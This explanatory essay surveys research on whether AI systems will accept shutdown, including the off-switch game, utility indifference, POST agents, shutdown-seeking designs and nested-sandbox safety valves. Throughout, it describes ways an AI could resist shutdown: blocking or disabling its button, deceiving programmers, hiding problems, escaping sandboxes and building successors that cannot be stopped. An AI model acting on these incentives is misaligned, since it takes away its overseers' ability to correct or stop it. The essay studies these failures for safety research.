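With t at 95 percent, the chance that the AI prefers to stay on is 2.5 percent for one other outcome, 4.5 percent for nine and 4.95 percent for 99. Options beyond the first few make almost no difference, because the chance can never exceed 5 percent. If t were 99 percent, it would stay below 1 percent however many outcomes the AI could reach. Nobody knows the real value of t, and it may change as an AI becomes more capable. If t fell from 95 to 80 percent while the number of other outcomes rose from 9 to 99, the chance would rise from 4.5 to 19.8 percent, and nearly all of that increase would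 come from training failing more often.

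## Does an AI that knows more have less reason to defer to people?

Instead of training an AI to like shutdown, developers may be able to build one that tries to do what people want but isn't certain what that is. Russell, who came up with the coffee robot example, helped develop this approach. If someone reaches for the off switch, the AI can infer that it was probably about to do something they don't want, so it has a reason to let them press it. But that reason depends on the AI's uncertainty about what people want, so it could weaken as a self-improving AI keeps learning.

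### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied this idea with a simple model. A robot is considering an action that is worth U to a person. The person knows U, but the robot knows only how likely each value is. It can:

- act without asking, which is worth U
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- propose the action and wait, so that the person either lets it go ahead (worth U) or switches it off (worth 0)

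The robot cares only about the person's utility, so any outcome is as good or bad for the robot as it is for the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person allows every good action and stops every bad one, the robot can't do better than wait for the person's decision. If the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, waiting is strictly better than both alternatives.

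Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise. Acting is worth 10p − 10(1 − p). Asking is worth 10p, because the person stops the action whenever it is bad. If p is 0.6, acting is worth 2 and asking is worth 6.

The coffee robot treats a person near its off switch much as it would treat lightning, since either might stop it from fetching the coffee. The robot in this game has a reason to treat them differently, because the person, unlike lightning, stops only bad plans.

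The advantage of asking shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. At p = 0.99, asking is worth 9.9 and acting is worth 9.8. The theorem assumes that asking has no drawback for the person, but if the delay made the outcome worth just 0.2 less to them, the robot would act without asking.

### What if the person makes mistakes?

The theorem also assumes that the person never errs. If 5 percent of the time she stops a good action or allows a bad one, asking is worth 9.5p − 0.5(1 − p), or 10(p − 0.05).

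| Probability that the action is good (p) | Act | Ask an unerring person | Ask a person who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0.90 | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

The robot stops asking the person once its confidence in the plan exceeds 95 percent, which is how often the person is right. It also stops asking if its confidence falls below 5 percent, but then it drops the plan and switches itself off.

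Learning tends to push the robot towards one of these extremes. Suppose it starts out 60 percent confident that the action is good and can test whether it is. If the test is right 90 percent of the time, the robot ends up either 93 percent or 14 percent confident, and still asks. If the test is right 99 percent of the time, it ends up about 99 percent or 1.5 percent confident, and no longer has a reason to ask.

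Sometimes we would want a robot to defer less. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. If the robot's 99 percent confidence is accurate, the person does better on average when it doesn't ask. But people can't tell from the outside whether that confidence is accurate.

They also consider a person who makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then:

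Advantage of asking = σ² × responsiveness − |μ| × P(the person overrules the robot's best guess)

Responsiveness here means the average rise in the person's chance of allowing the action for each extra unit of U. As the robot learns, σ² falls towards zero and so does the first term, which depends on it, so the robot keeps asking only if it expects the person almost never to overrule it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

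A designer could keep the robot asking by making it less confident than the evidence justifies. But if the true probability is 0.99 and the robot acts as if it were 0.6, the person gets 9.4 from each decision instead of 9.8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this kind of loss grows when the robot has more actions to choose from.

### Fully updated deference

An AI might defer to people because they know something about its goal that it doesn't. But a capable AI could learn this in other ways, for example by watching what people do. Once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer, and if it expects to reach that point, it may have a reason to resist shutdown now. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this general difficulty the "problem of fully updated deference".

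We can see this by giving the robot a fourth option, which is to disable its off switch, study the person and then decide. At p = 0.6, asking the person, who errs 5 percent of the time, is worth 5.5. If studying her would let the robot judge the action with a 1 percent error rate, the fourth option is worth 10(0.6 − 0.01), or 5.9. The robot then does better to disable the switch, even though it is still very uncertain. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, the person's response is the only source of information about U, and they acknowledge that a robot with other sources might behave this way.

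If designers made the AI believe that it can't learn what people want by observing them, it would have no reason to let them choose, because their choices would reveal nothing about what they want. A person who answers at random has an error rate of 50 percent, so asking her is worth only 10(0.6 − 0.5), or 1, while acting is worth 2. To avoid this, designers would need the person's answer to be informative and everything else about her uninformative, which is hard to imagine when people leave so much evidence of their wishes in what they write and do.

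Scott Alexander discusses the dispute between Yudkowsky's institute and Russell's group in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). He imagines an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour, but isn't sure which colour that is. This AI might well ask us about colours. But if we tried to stop it from making paperclips, it would gain nothing by listening, because it has no doubts about whether to make them.

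A defender of Russell's approach can reply that this AI started with the wrong set of possibilities. If the AI had given some probability to what people actually want and updated correctly, it would eventually have learned that they don't want a universe of paperclips. By then, it would resist shutdown only when shutdown was a mistake by our own standards. This seems right, but it requires designers to give the AI a good enough set of possibilities at the start, and an off switch is supposed to protect us if they don't.

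### When the AI has the wrong model of our wishes

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, works out what can happen when designers make this kind of mistake. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game, in which an AI learns what a person wants from what she does.)

In Carey's example, an AI chooses between a safe action, worth 1, and a risky one, which is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on what the person wants. There is also a 10 percent chance that a programmer has made a sign error that makes the AI count the −50 as +54. An AI with this error takes the risky action whatever the person tells it. There is a 5 percent chance that the AI has the error and the risky action is worth −50, which lowers the expected value by 2.5. Since the other 95 percent of cases can add at most 1.9, people would do better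 never to use the AI.

Giving the AI the option to shut down on request doesn't help. The faulty AI thinks the risky action is best whatever the person wants, so it can only interpret an order to stop as a mistake. Learning more about the person doesn't help either. Even if the AI became certain that she has the wishes that make the action disastrous, it would expect to gain 54 from taking it.

If the designers instead hard-code the AI to obey an order to stop, the person can use it safely, with an expected value of 0.9. But if the AI can avoid the situations in which the order works, the faulty version will do so, and the expected loss returns. Carey therefore wants a small, separately verified shutdown module that would work even if the rest of the system were badly wrong.

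Designers could also test the AI's understanding before they trust it. Under one proposal, a person makes the decisions for a while, and the AI takes over only if it predicted them accurately. But suppose the AI can't distinguish a good action from a bad one, and performs the bad one whenever it means to do either. If the person chooses the good action every time, the AI will judge its own predictions to be perfect, take over, and perform the bad action repeatedly.

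Carey shows that such failures are possible but does not estimate how likely they are. The 10 percent chance of a sign error is only an illustration, and designers would probably notice an error this crude. But the theorem holds only if the AI's model of people is right, and a subtler error in that model could be much harder to find.

### When the answer might be misleading

An AI can refuse to defer even when its model is sound. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) uses Russell's example of an AI assistant, Rob, deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her. Booking without asking is therefore worth 10 on average. Asking first is worth 18, because there is a 60 percent chance that she will approve, and the booking would then be worth 30 on average.

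In a second version, Rob is more confident and thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90. Booking is now worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. But Rob might get the wrong answer because the line is noisy or because Alice is lying to Rob or to herself. If the chance of a wrong answer is above about 1.2 percent, Rob does better to book without asking. In the first version the threshold is about 31 percent, so Rob can tolerate far fewer wrong answers when it is more confident.

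Rob never prefers to avoid Alice's answer in this example, because it can always ignore what it hears (Good's theorem). But deferring means doing what she says rather than hearing her answer and then deciding. If 2 percent of her answers are wrong, deferring is worth slightly less than 40, while hearing her answer and then deciding is worth exactly 40, because Rob books the hotel whatever she says.

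Neth also doubts that a real AI would always want to hear the answer. Designers might want an AI to pay special attention to the worst possible outcomes, and such an AI may prefer to avoid evidence that could mislead it. An AI could also have reason to avoid the answer if it doubted that it would update its probabilities as Good's theorem requires. No practical computer could do so in every case.

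Neth accepts that Rob is in a sense rational to book if its confidence is reasonable, but he says this brings back the problem that the game was meant to solve. Designers were supposed to leave the AI uncertain because they couldn't specify exactly what people want. If deference depends on the AI's initial probabilities, they have to get those right instead, and this may be just as hard. For example, an AI might have a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If it started out too confident that we wouldn't mind, it might go ahead without asking.

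His argument shows that deference isn't guaranteed, but not how often it would fail. He thinks the probability of failure is substantial because people often send misleading signals about what they want. He also grants that today's AI systems don't obviously maximise expected utility, so the theorem and the hotel example may not describe them.

### When each side knows something different

Alice knows whether she would like the hotel, even if Rob can't be sure of her answer. In practice, the AI will often have information that the person lacks. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe an AI that helps a person delete some files. She knows which version of the operating system she has, and the AI knows whether its code was written for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these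 payoffs:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the person can't tell which code it has. Her best policy is then to allow the code on version 2.0 and refuse it on version 1.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the AI instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 1.75. So an AI may bypass a person even when it shares her goal and she never makes a reasoning mistake.

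Garber and colleagues prove that an AI can always defer to a person without lowering the payoff if she knows everything it knows, and that it never needs to defer if it knows everything she knows. The second result is the clearest formal support for the claim that an AI's knowledge weakens human control, since an AI that knew everything we know, including our wishes, would not need to ask us.

Between these extremes, more knowledge can increase or decrease how much the AI defers. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the AI always asks when the person can see only the first digit of the version number. When she can see the whole number, the AI defers to her less, even though she is better informed. It runs one of its two types of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33. In another example, the AI defers less when it is less informed.

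This happens because new information lets the AI and the person coordinate in new ways, and the best of these may involve the AI asking more or less often. The person can also learn from the fact that the AI asks. If it asks only about modern code, the person can infer from a question that the code is modern. Letting the AI send messages doesn't necessarily make it defer more either. In one construction, adding a single possible message changes the AI from always asking to asking very rarely. But if the AI can report everything it has observed, it can always defer.

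Garber and colleagues don't know how often examples like these arise outside the model, which covers a single decision and assumes that asking questions has no downside. The result about full reporting seems useful, though people could take in only a fraction of what a very capable AI observed.

### Could the AI stay uncertain?

An AI might never learn everything about what people want. For example, watching someone take the only road out of a village doesn't show whether she is going to the bank or the bakery. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a general version of this. If every action that is best for a person's true goal is also best for some other goal, an AI that sees her take one of those actions can't be certain which goal she has, however rational she is. The paper treats this as a limitation of learning by observation.

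Such a limit could help people keep control, but only if asking them would resolve the AI's uncertainty. The AI has a reason to ask the woman on the road where she is going only because she knows the answer. An AI that kept improving might also keep inventing plans that nobody had considered. People's past behaviour might be a poor guide to whether they would approve of those plans, so the AI could encounter new uncertainties as fast as it resolved old ones.

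People also change their minds. Suppose the robot is 99 percent sure that an action is good, and each month there is a 2 percent chance that the person's wishes reverse. If it learns nothing new, its confidence falls to 97 percent after one month, 95.2 percent after two and 93.4 percent after three. By the third month, it has a reason to ask again. This is a good reason to keep people involved, but the robot could also keep its information up to date by watching people.

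Neth mentions the worse possibility that Rob's proposal might itself change what Alice wants. An AI that scores well when people are satisfied could have a reason to make their wishes easier to satisfy. It might then make sure that people don't want to switch it off, while still letting them do so whenever they like.

### Could it defer for another reason?

In the off-switch game, the person's decision matters to the robot only as information about U. People often defer for other reasons. You might leave a friend's letter unopened even if you were sure she would let you read it, because it is hers.

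Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, compares this to telling his dog to drop something disgusting. The dog would prefer to eat it, but once told to drop it, he prefers to obey. Similarly, an AI that respects people's preferences wouldn't be indifferent between obeying a request to shut down and ignoring it, even if the consequences were otherwise the same.

We can add this to the example by subtracting a penalty from the robot's utility whenever it bypasses the person. With a 5 percent error rate, the robot gains 10p − 9.5 by acting instead of asking, which is at most 0.5. If the penalty is more than 0.5, the robot asks even when it is completely certain. This reason to defer doesn't depend on the robot being uncertain, so learning more doesn't remove it.

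Thorstad adds that a request to shut down is evidence that something terrible may be about to happen. Suppose the bad outcome in the example is worth −1,000 instead of −10. At p = 0.99, acting is then worth −0.1 and asking is worth 8.9. The robot would have to be about 99.95 percent sure before it acted without asking. An AI that understood what was at stake would therefore be much more willing to defer when a disaster was possible.

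This is reassuring about an AI whose values are roughly right, but not about Carey's faulty AI, which counts the disaster as a gain. Thorstad answers that we need an argument for expecting an AI to be so unconcerned about people's wishes. He gives the example of his dog, which doesn't always obey him but won't eat him.

An AI's respect for a person's decision also has to outweigh what the AI would gain by ignoring it. If the action were worth ±1,000 instead of ±10, the most the robot could gain by not asking would rise from 0.5 to 50, and a penalty of 0.5 would make little difference. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) finds the same problem in a toy model of a "child" agent that earns one reward for its own task and another for caring. The child can disable the "mother" who supervises it, and it does so if the reward for care is less than about 82 percent of the reward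 for its task. If the task reward is 6, the reward for care has to be at least 4.9, and if the task reward doubles, the reward for care has to double too.

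## Can an AI be built to grow more capable and still accept shutdown?

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) describe another problem with penalising an AI for bypassing people. If an AI would benefit from deceiving its programmers but is penalised for "deception", it has a reason to look for ways of misleading them that the definition doesn't cover. Even if it never finds one, the programmers have built a machine that searches for ways to harm them. Soares and colleagues compare this to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread, to compete with the heating coil. They would rather build an AI that has no incentive to deceive its programmers.

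They call an AI corrigible if it does at least four things:

- It tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, if they break, or at least tells the programmers.
- It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

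A self-improving AI could do the first three and still escape control by building a successor with no off switch. Soares and colleagues therefore want a corrigible AI to create new agents only if those agents are corrigible too.

### Making an AI indifferent to its button

"Corrigibility" (Soares et al., 2015) simplifies the problem by considering a hypothetical AI with a shutdown button. The AI uses an ordinary utility function, U_N, unless its programmers press the button, in which case it uses U_S, which rewards shutting down. This AI will shut down when the button is pressed, but it may also try to influence whether the button is pressed.

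Suppose, with invented numbers, that carrying on is worth 10 to the AI and the programmers have a 50 percent chance of pressing the shutdown button. The AI can block the button, which cuts that chance to 10 percent, or provoke the programmers, which raises it to 90 percent. Either action lowers the value of carrying on to 9.

| Value of shutting down | Leave the button alone | Block it | Provoke a press |
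|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 15 | 12.5 | 9.6 | 14.4 |

An AI resists shutdown if it values shutdown less than carrying on, but if it values shutdown more, it might do something harmful on purpose so that people switch it off. If both are worth 10 to the AI, it leaves the button alone, but 10 won't remain the right value for shutdown. If the AI wins the lottery, for example, carrying on might be worth 50, and it would have a reason to block the button again.

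Soares and colleagues therefore adapted a technique called utility indifference from the researcher Stuart Armstrong, which recalculates the value of shutdown for every action the AI might take:

Utility if nobody presses the button: U_N

Utility if someone presses it: U_S + f

f = E[U_N if nobody presses] − E[U_S if someone presses]

If someone presses the button, f adds the utility the AI would have expected from carrying on and subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. For any action, the AI then expects the same utility whether or not the button is pressed, so it won't give up anything to make a press more or less likely.

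Unfortunately, the AI won't give up anything to keep the button working either. Soares and colleagues imagine an AI that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose the project is worth 100, or 99 if the AI takes the time to make the machines obey a stop command. If the machines can't stop when someone presses the button, U_S is −1,000, and if they can, it is 0. Without the stop command, the correction term f is 100 − (−1,000) = 1,100, so shutdown is worth −1,000 + 1,100 = 100. With the command, shutdown is worth 99. The AI leaves the command out because f cancels the whole loss from the disaster.

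They prove that this happens however small the saving and however large the disaster. An AI that kept adding hardware or rewriting its own code would let its shutdown behaviour lapse wherever keeping it was even slightly inconvenient. *Human Control* (2023), by Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, similarly concludes that an indifferent AI doesn't prepare for a shutdown instruction and may build successors that ignore it. When the AI is compensated also matters. In a naive version that Carey had examined earlier, the AI received its compensation only if it entered a situation where people could press the button, so it could still have a reason to avoid such situations.

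Utility indifference has another odd effect, because the AI plans as though nobody will ever press the button. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only if the coin landed heads, so the AI expects 10 and builds the arm. An AI that couldn't reach its own button might instead commit to doing something destructive after bad news, so that people would press the button.

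Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypotheticals might fix this last fault. They found the successor problem harder. Telling the AI to preserve shutdown "at all costs" would not work, because it might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) claims to meet their conditions for accepting shutdown and leaving the button alone, whatever goal the AI starts with. But the method needs a separate extension to cover new agents, so a successor still doesn't inherit corrigibility automatically.

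### Why a preference is enough to cause trouble

In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley shows that weak conditions are enough to make an agent interfere with its shutdown button. His agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Its choice affects only how likely the button is to be pressed. Thornley derives his first theorem from six assumptions.

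1. The agent looks ahead and predicts what it would get if someone pressed the button and if nobody did. Suppose it expects to complete 4 tasks with a press and 10 without one.
2. It doesn't care whether it tampered with the button, only about what happens afterwards. The 10 tasks are worth the same to it either way.
3. Exchanging results that it values equally doesn't change how much it values a gamble. All three actions are therefore gambles between the same two results, with different odds.
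4. It prefers a higher chance of the better result. So preventing a press beats leaving the button alone, which beats getting it pressed.
5. Its preferences are transitive, meaning that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
6. Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available, so this ranking holds whenever it faces the choice.

An agent that prefers carrying on to being shut down will reliably try to stop anyone from pressing its shutdown button. By the same reasoning, an agent that prefers being shut down will try to get the button pressed. Only an agent with no preference between the two has no reason to interfere.

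None of the assumptions includes a wish to survive, and most are standard in decision theory. But Thornley's agent, like Russell's coffee robot, loses nothing by interfering, so the theorem doesn't show how much the agent would risk to interfere.

### Agents that don't compare long runs with short ones

Thornley proposes giving the agent no preference between the two results, which is different from making it value them equally. If you value two jobs exactly equally, an extra £50 a year should decide between them, but if you can't rank a career in law against one in music, an extra £50 probably won't help you choose. Similarly, an agent with this kind of gap in its preferences wouldn't start to resist shutdown if its prospects improved slightly.

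In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes giving agents "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories" (POST). A trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. The agent may prefer one two-hour trajectory to another in which it gets less done, but it has no preference between a two-hour trajectory and a five-hour one. Thornley proves that POST, together with some other conditions, leads an agent to maximise expected utility while ignoring how its actions affect the probability of each trajectory length.

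Suppose an agent can do its job normally or spend one unit of effort on jamming the off switch:

| | Achieved in a short run | Achieved in a long run | Chance of a long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work normally | 3 | 8 | 50% |
| Jam the switch | 2 | 7 | 90% |

An ordinary agent jams the switch because it expects 6.5 from doing so and 5.5 from working normally. Thornley's agent ignores the last column. Jamming the switch would leave it worse off in both a short run and a long one, so it works normally. This relies on resistance using up something the agent values. If jamming the switch used up nothing it values, the agent would have no reason to choose either option.

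In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tried to train agents to behave this way. They reduce an agent's reward if it keeps choosing runs of the same length, so it does best to vary the length at random. Within each length, the agent still gets more reward for doing the task well.

They used small grid worlds, like simple video games, in which an agent collects coins and can step on a button that changes how long the game lasts. A measure called Neutrality shows how evenly the agent spreads its choices between lengths:

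Neutrality = −Σ P(length) × log₂ P(length)

When a game can have two lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1, one that chooses the long game 90 percent of the time scores 0.47, and one that always makes the same choice scores 0. A second measure, Usefulness, is the number of coins the agent collects divided by the most it could have collected in a game of that length.

Thornley and colleagues had already found that simple agents could learn to do well on both measures. In the 2026 tests, agents with neural networks scored 11 or 18 percent higher on Usefulness than agents with a conventional reward, depending on which of two standard training algorithms the researchers used.

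They also fine-tuned two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tested them in a new kind of situation, where a model could pay to influence when shutdown would happen. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* gives these results before and after training:

| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 0.62 → 0.30 | 0.42 → 0.23 |
| Share of prompts on which this was the likeliest choice | 0.59 → 0.01 | 0.53 → 0.00 |

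The first row matters more than the second if the model chooses at random according to its probabilities, as language models often do. Qwen would then still pay to influence its shutdown about 30 percent of the time, despite the near-complete success that the second row suggests. The result is encouraging because the training carried over to a situation it hadn't covered, but the experiment is still far from a test of a large model with real work to finish.

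### What does neutrality cost?

Thorstad objects that a neutral agent, one indifferent to how long it runs, will often do less good. In his example, a game lasts two steps, but the agent can add three more by pressing a button. An ordinary agent learns to press it because the extra time lets it collect another coin. A neutral agent presses it only about half the time. If a short game offered 1 coin and a long one 100, the neutral agent would average 50.5 coins and the ordinary agent 100. Yet both would get a perfect score for Usefulness, because choosing the short game doesn't lower that score. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that this measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense.

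Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who argues that he shouldn't pay his taxes because he'd rather have the money whether or not he goes to jail. This person overlooks that not paying makes jail more likely. The neutral agent similarly does its best in whatever time it gets, without considering that it could get more.

Some of this lost performance is intended, since people who want an off switch don't want the AI deciding how long it should run. They can always choose to leave it on. But sometimes an AI needs to protect itself to be useful. A neutral rover on Mars might not spend battery power on avoiding a cliff if falling would only cut short its running time. Thorstad calls this kind of loss a "safety tax", and thinks we should find out how likely AIs are to resist shutdown before we decide to accept the loss.

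The design also doesn't ensure that an agent's successors will accept shutdown. Thornley's version of the shutdown problem requires an agent to shut down when someone presses the button, to leave the button alone and otherwise to pursue its goals competently, but not to build successors that do the same. If a run ends when the original agent shuts down, the agent might prefer a successor that nobody can stop, because such a successor would get more done. Designers could instead count the run as continuing until every successor has stopped. The agent then wouldn't give anything up to keep a successor running, but it wouldn't give anything up to add an off switch either, since an off switch only changes how long the run is likely to last. People would have to train the successor to be neutral too.

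### Would it stop if we asked?

Thorstad also disputes how much we can learn about a disaster from Thornley's theorem. The agent in the theorem chooses what to do about the button before anyone has asked it to shut down, so the theorem describes its unconditional preferences. In an emergency, the preference that matters is conditional, meaning what the agent would rather do given that someone has asked it to stop. Thorstad's dog, for example, acted on a conditional preference when he dropped what he was eating on command.

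Thorstad adds a step to Thornley's model: a person may first ask the agent to shut down. If the agent treats the request as a warning of disaster, Thornley's own reasoning implies that it will favour shutdown. If the agent cares about respecting the request, it is no longer indifferent to having tampered with the button, and Thornley's proof fails because it assumes that indifference.

Thornley argues that it would be hard to train an agent to dislike tampering with its shutdown button. Thorstad replies that developers would need to train this dislike only if the agent were otherwise inclined to cause a catastrophe and ignore people begging it to stop.

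His argument works best for an agent that has already received the request. An agent that expects a request can act earlier to prevent it, for instance by hiding a problem so that nobody sees a reason to ask. Under Thorstad's statement of the problem, an AI must not prevent shutdown requests where its actions would lead to catastrophe. A preference for obeying requests isn't enough to ensure this, because the AI would also have to want people to be in a position to make them.

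*Absolutist AI* (2023) proposes to meet this need with duties. The AI would prefer that nobody pressed its shutdown button, but would recognise duties not to interfere and to comply. Designers then wouldn't have to balance the value of shutdown against the value of carrying on, which the paper describes as nearly impossible. However, the AI would have a reason to look for loopholes in its duties, so designers would have to state them precisely and train them in reliably. Soares and colleagues raised a similar objection to penalties.

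Companies now write duties of this kind in ordinary language. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model not to undermine people's ability to correct, retrain or shut it down, though it may express disagreement. OpenAI's Model Spec tells its models not to pursue self-preservation, avoiding shutdown or gathering resources as ends in themselves. Read literally, that wording doesn't cover the case Omohundro described, in which an AI seeks resources and survival as means to something else. The rules must also affect what a model does, since it can describe a rule correctly without following it.

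Unlike an indifferent or neutral AI, one that respected people's wishes would at least have a reason to make the effort to ensure its successor could be shut down. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to shape any models it helps develop as the people in charge intend, and not to preserve its own traits. But wanting a successor to be corrigible isn't enough to make it so, the same problem Salib's AI faced when it tried to pass on its love of bending metal.

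### An AI that wants to be switched off

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes giving an AI a single final goal of being shut down. People would make it hard for the AI to achieve this on its own, and would offer to switch it off in return for useful work.

"Shutdown-Seeking AI" proposes giving an AI the goal of being shut down. Developers could, for example, keep the shutdown button in a safe with a cryptographic lock. An AI that can't break the code has to earn access by completing tasks. If it learns to hack, it opens the safe and switches itself off, and its developers discover the dangerous ability without anyone being hurt. Developers could also put the shutdown instructions on a website, so that an AI that gets onto the internet can use them to switch itself off.

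Shutdown may also be easier than other goals to define and reward in training, and it removes the need for endless checking. Bostrom's hypothetical AI keeps counting its paperclips because it can never be sure it has made 32, but an AI that has shut down can't check anything. A running AI is also unlikely to believe it has shut down, since, as Descartes pointed out, anything that thinks can be sure that it exists.

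Soares and colleagues had rejected the idea of an AI that aims to be shut down, because it would try to manipulate people into switching it off. Goldstein and Robinson give the example of an AI that is supposed to draw cute animals but draws disturbing pictures so that people will get rid of it. They would adjust the next version so that misbehaviour was a slower route to shutdown than doing the job. They might reduce its computing power until it was barely running and could no longer cause trouble, without switching it off completely. This seems reasonable for disturbing pictures, but it is much less reassuring if the first thing the AI tries is an attack on a hospital.

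The plan could go wrong in other ways. The AI might learn to value pressing the button rather than shutting down, and disconnect the button so it could keep pressing it. It might resist having its goal changed, so it wouldn't be fully corrigible. If it believed it was identical to all its copies, it might even try to destroy the world to make sure none of them survived. And an AI that can easily switch itself off won't get much done, an objection that *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) also raises.

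Goldstein and Robinson suggest using shutdown-seeking AIs to test the development process, then deploying AIs with other goals. They admit that the deployed AIs could not be relied on to switch themselves off if they became dangerous.

Goldstein and Robinson also consider that an AI that has to make paperclips to earn its shutdown might build specialist AIs to help, and that these might not want to shut down. They expect the original AI to worry, as human developers do, that its helpers could be dangerous, and to give them the same safe goal. But the original AI's worry is much narrower than ours, because it only needs its helpers not to stop it from shutting down and doesn't care what they do afterwards.

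### A valve that dangerous ability opens

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) develops the idea into a more detailed design. The AI's primary goal is to shut itself down, and its secondary goal is to help people if it can't. It runs inside two nested sandboxes, which are closed computing environments. The outer sandbox is as strong as people can make it, and the inner one is deliberately weaker. A simple, reliable shutdown button sits outside the inner sandbox but inside the outer one.

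The idea is to make every dangerous ability a quick way out of the inner sandbox. If people worry that the AI could gain unrestricted access to the web, they can set up a page that opens the inner sandbox when visited. If they worry about manipulation, they can let the AI out for solving puzzles about what other people are thinking, which should be easier than manipulating a real person. The AI helps monitor for these abilities because its goal is to get out.

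Conitzer gives the conditions under which the design would guarantee that developers never create a dangerous AI. For every dangerous level of ability, there must be a lower level at which an AI can escape from the inner sandbox. Developers must test an AI between the two levels before they build a more powerful one. That AI must immediately escape and press the button, and the developers must then stop building stronger AIs.

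He calls these assumptions "rather strong", and self-improvement particularly threatens two of them. An AI that improved itself rapidly could jump past the level at which it should have shut down before anyone had tested it there. Developers in a race might also respond to a shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox and trying again, until they had an AI that could break out of both sandboxes. The design treats the ability to release new AIs into the world as one of the dangers that should trigger shutdown before the AI uses it, rather than giving a successor its own sandboxes and shutdown goal.

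Even an AI that wants to shut down might wait until it has finished its secondary task if earlier training taught it to complete every objective it receives. It might make large changes to the world in the process. People might also come to depend on an AI that works well for years before solving the puzzle. Conitzer therefore prefers puzzles that an AI will either solve immediately or never solve.

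He presents the valve as a failsafe to use alongside other methods, which is probably its best use. If the AI's secondary goal is already safe and the shutdown goal does nothing, people lose some computing time. If the secondary goal is dangerous, they may find out in time. But adding the valve could do harm if the AI chose a destructive way of shutting down.

### Improvement without an agent that seeks it

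In all these designs, a single agent becomes more capable and people try to make it accept control. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that AI can improve without such an agent. Drexler describes a large collection of AI services, each with a bounded task such as translating a document, designing a part or testing software. Improving AI also consists of bounded tasks, so services can increasingly automate it. This is still a form of recursive improvement, but it happens through the development process, and no service needs to seek more ability for itself.

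A translation service, for instance, may know a lot about the world because that helps it translate. When a better version becomes available, its developers replace it, and this disrupts no plans because the old service has none that depend on its staying in use. Drexler expects AI agents to exist, but as products of this process rather than the source of progress. He also thinks that strongly self-modifying agents would become less useful as they became easier to build, because by then services could already do the work people might have wanted such agents for.

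In Drexler's proposal, the people running the development process decide which AI services to build, test and release, so a new service's corrigibility doesn't have to depend on the goals of the one before it. Drexler argues that people can guide and monitor the process without approving every step, so oversight needn't slow research down much. But they may no longer understand what the process is producing. Drexler also warns that the services could help someone build a dangerous agent, and says more research is needed on how to keep such a system from behaving like an agent.

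AI development in late 2026 only partly fits his description. People still direct it, but they give much of the work to general-purpose models that act as agents for hours at a time and are far less specialized than a translation service. People choose these models partly because handing over a whole task is easier than dividing it into small ones.

Dividing the work among many systems can also make it harder to stop. The law professor Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that halting an AI system at one point may leave its activity running elsewhere, because many people and companies control the parts. Of the forty AI governance instruments he surveyed, only seven contained binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully explained how to coordinate a stop or when the system could restart.

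## Do more capable models resist shutdown more in experiments?

Thornley's neutral agents and Conitzer's valve are precautions against an AI that would otherwise resist shutdown, and some of today's language models do resist it in experiments. So far, how much a model resists has depended much more on its developer and the wording of its instructions than on its general ability. We might have expected the most capable models to resist the most, if gaining options gives an AI more reason to stay on.

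### Maths problems with an off switch

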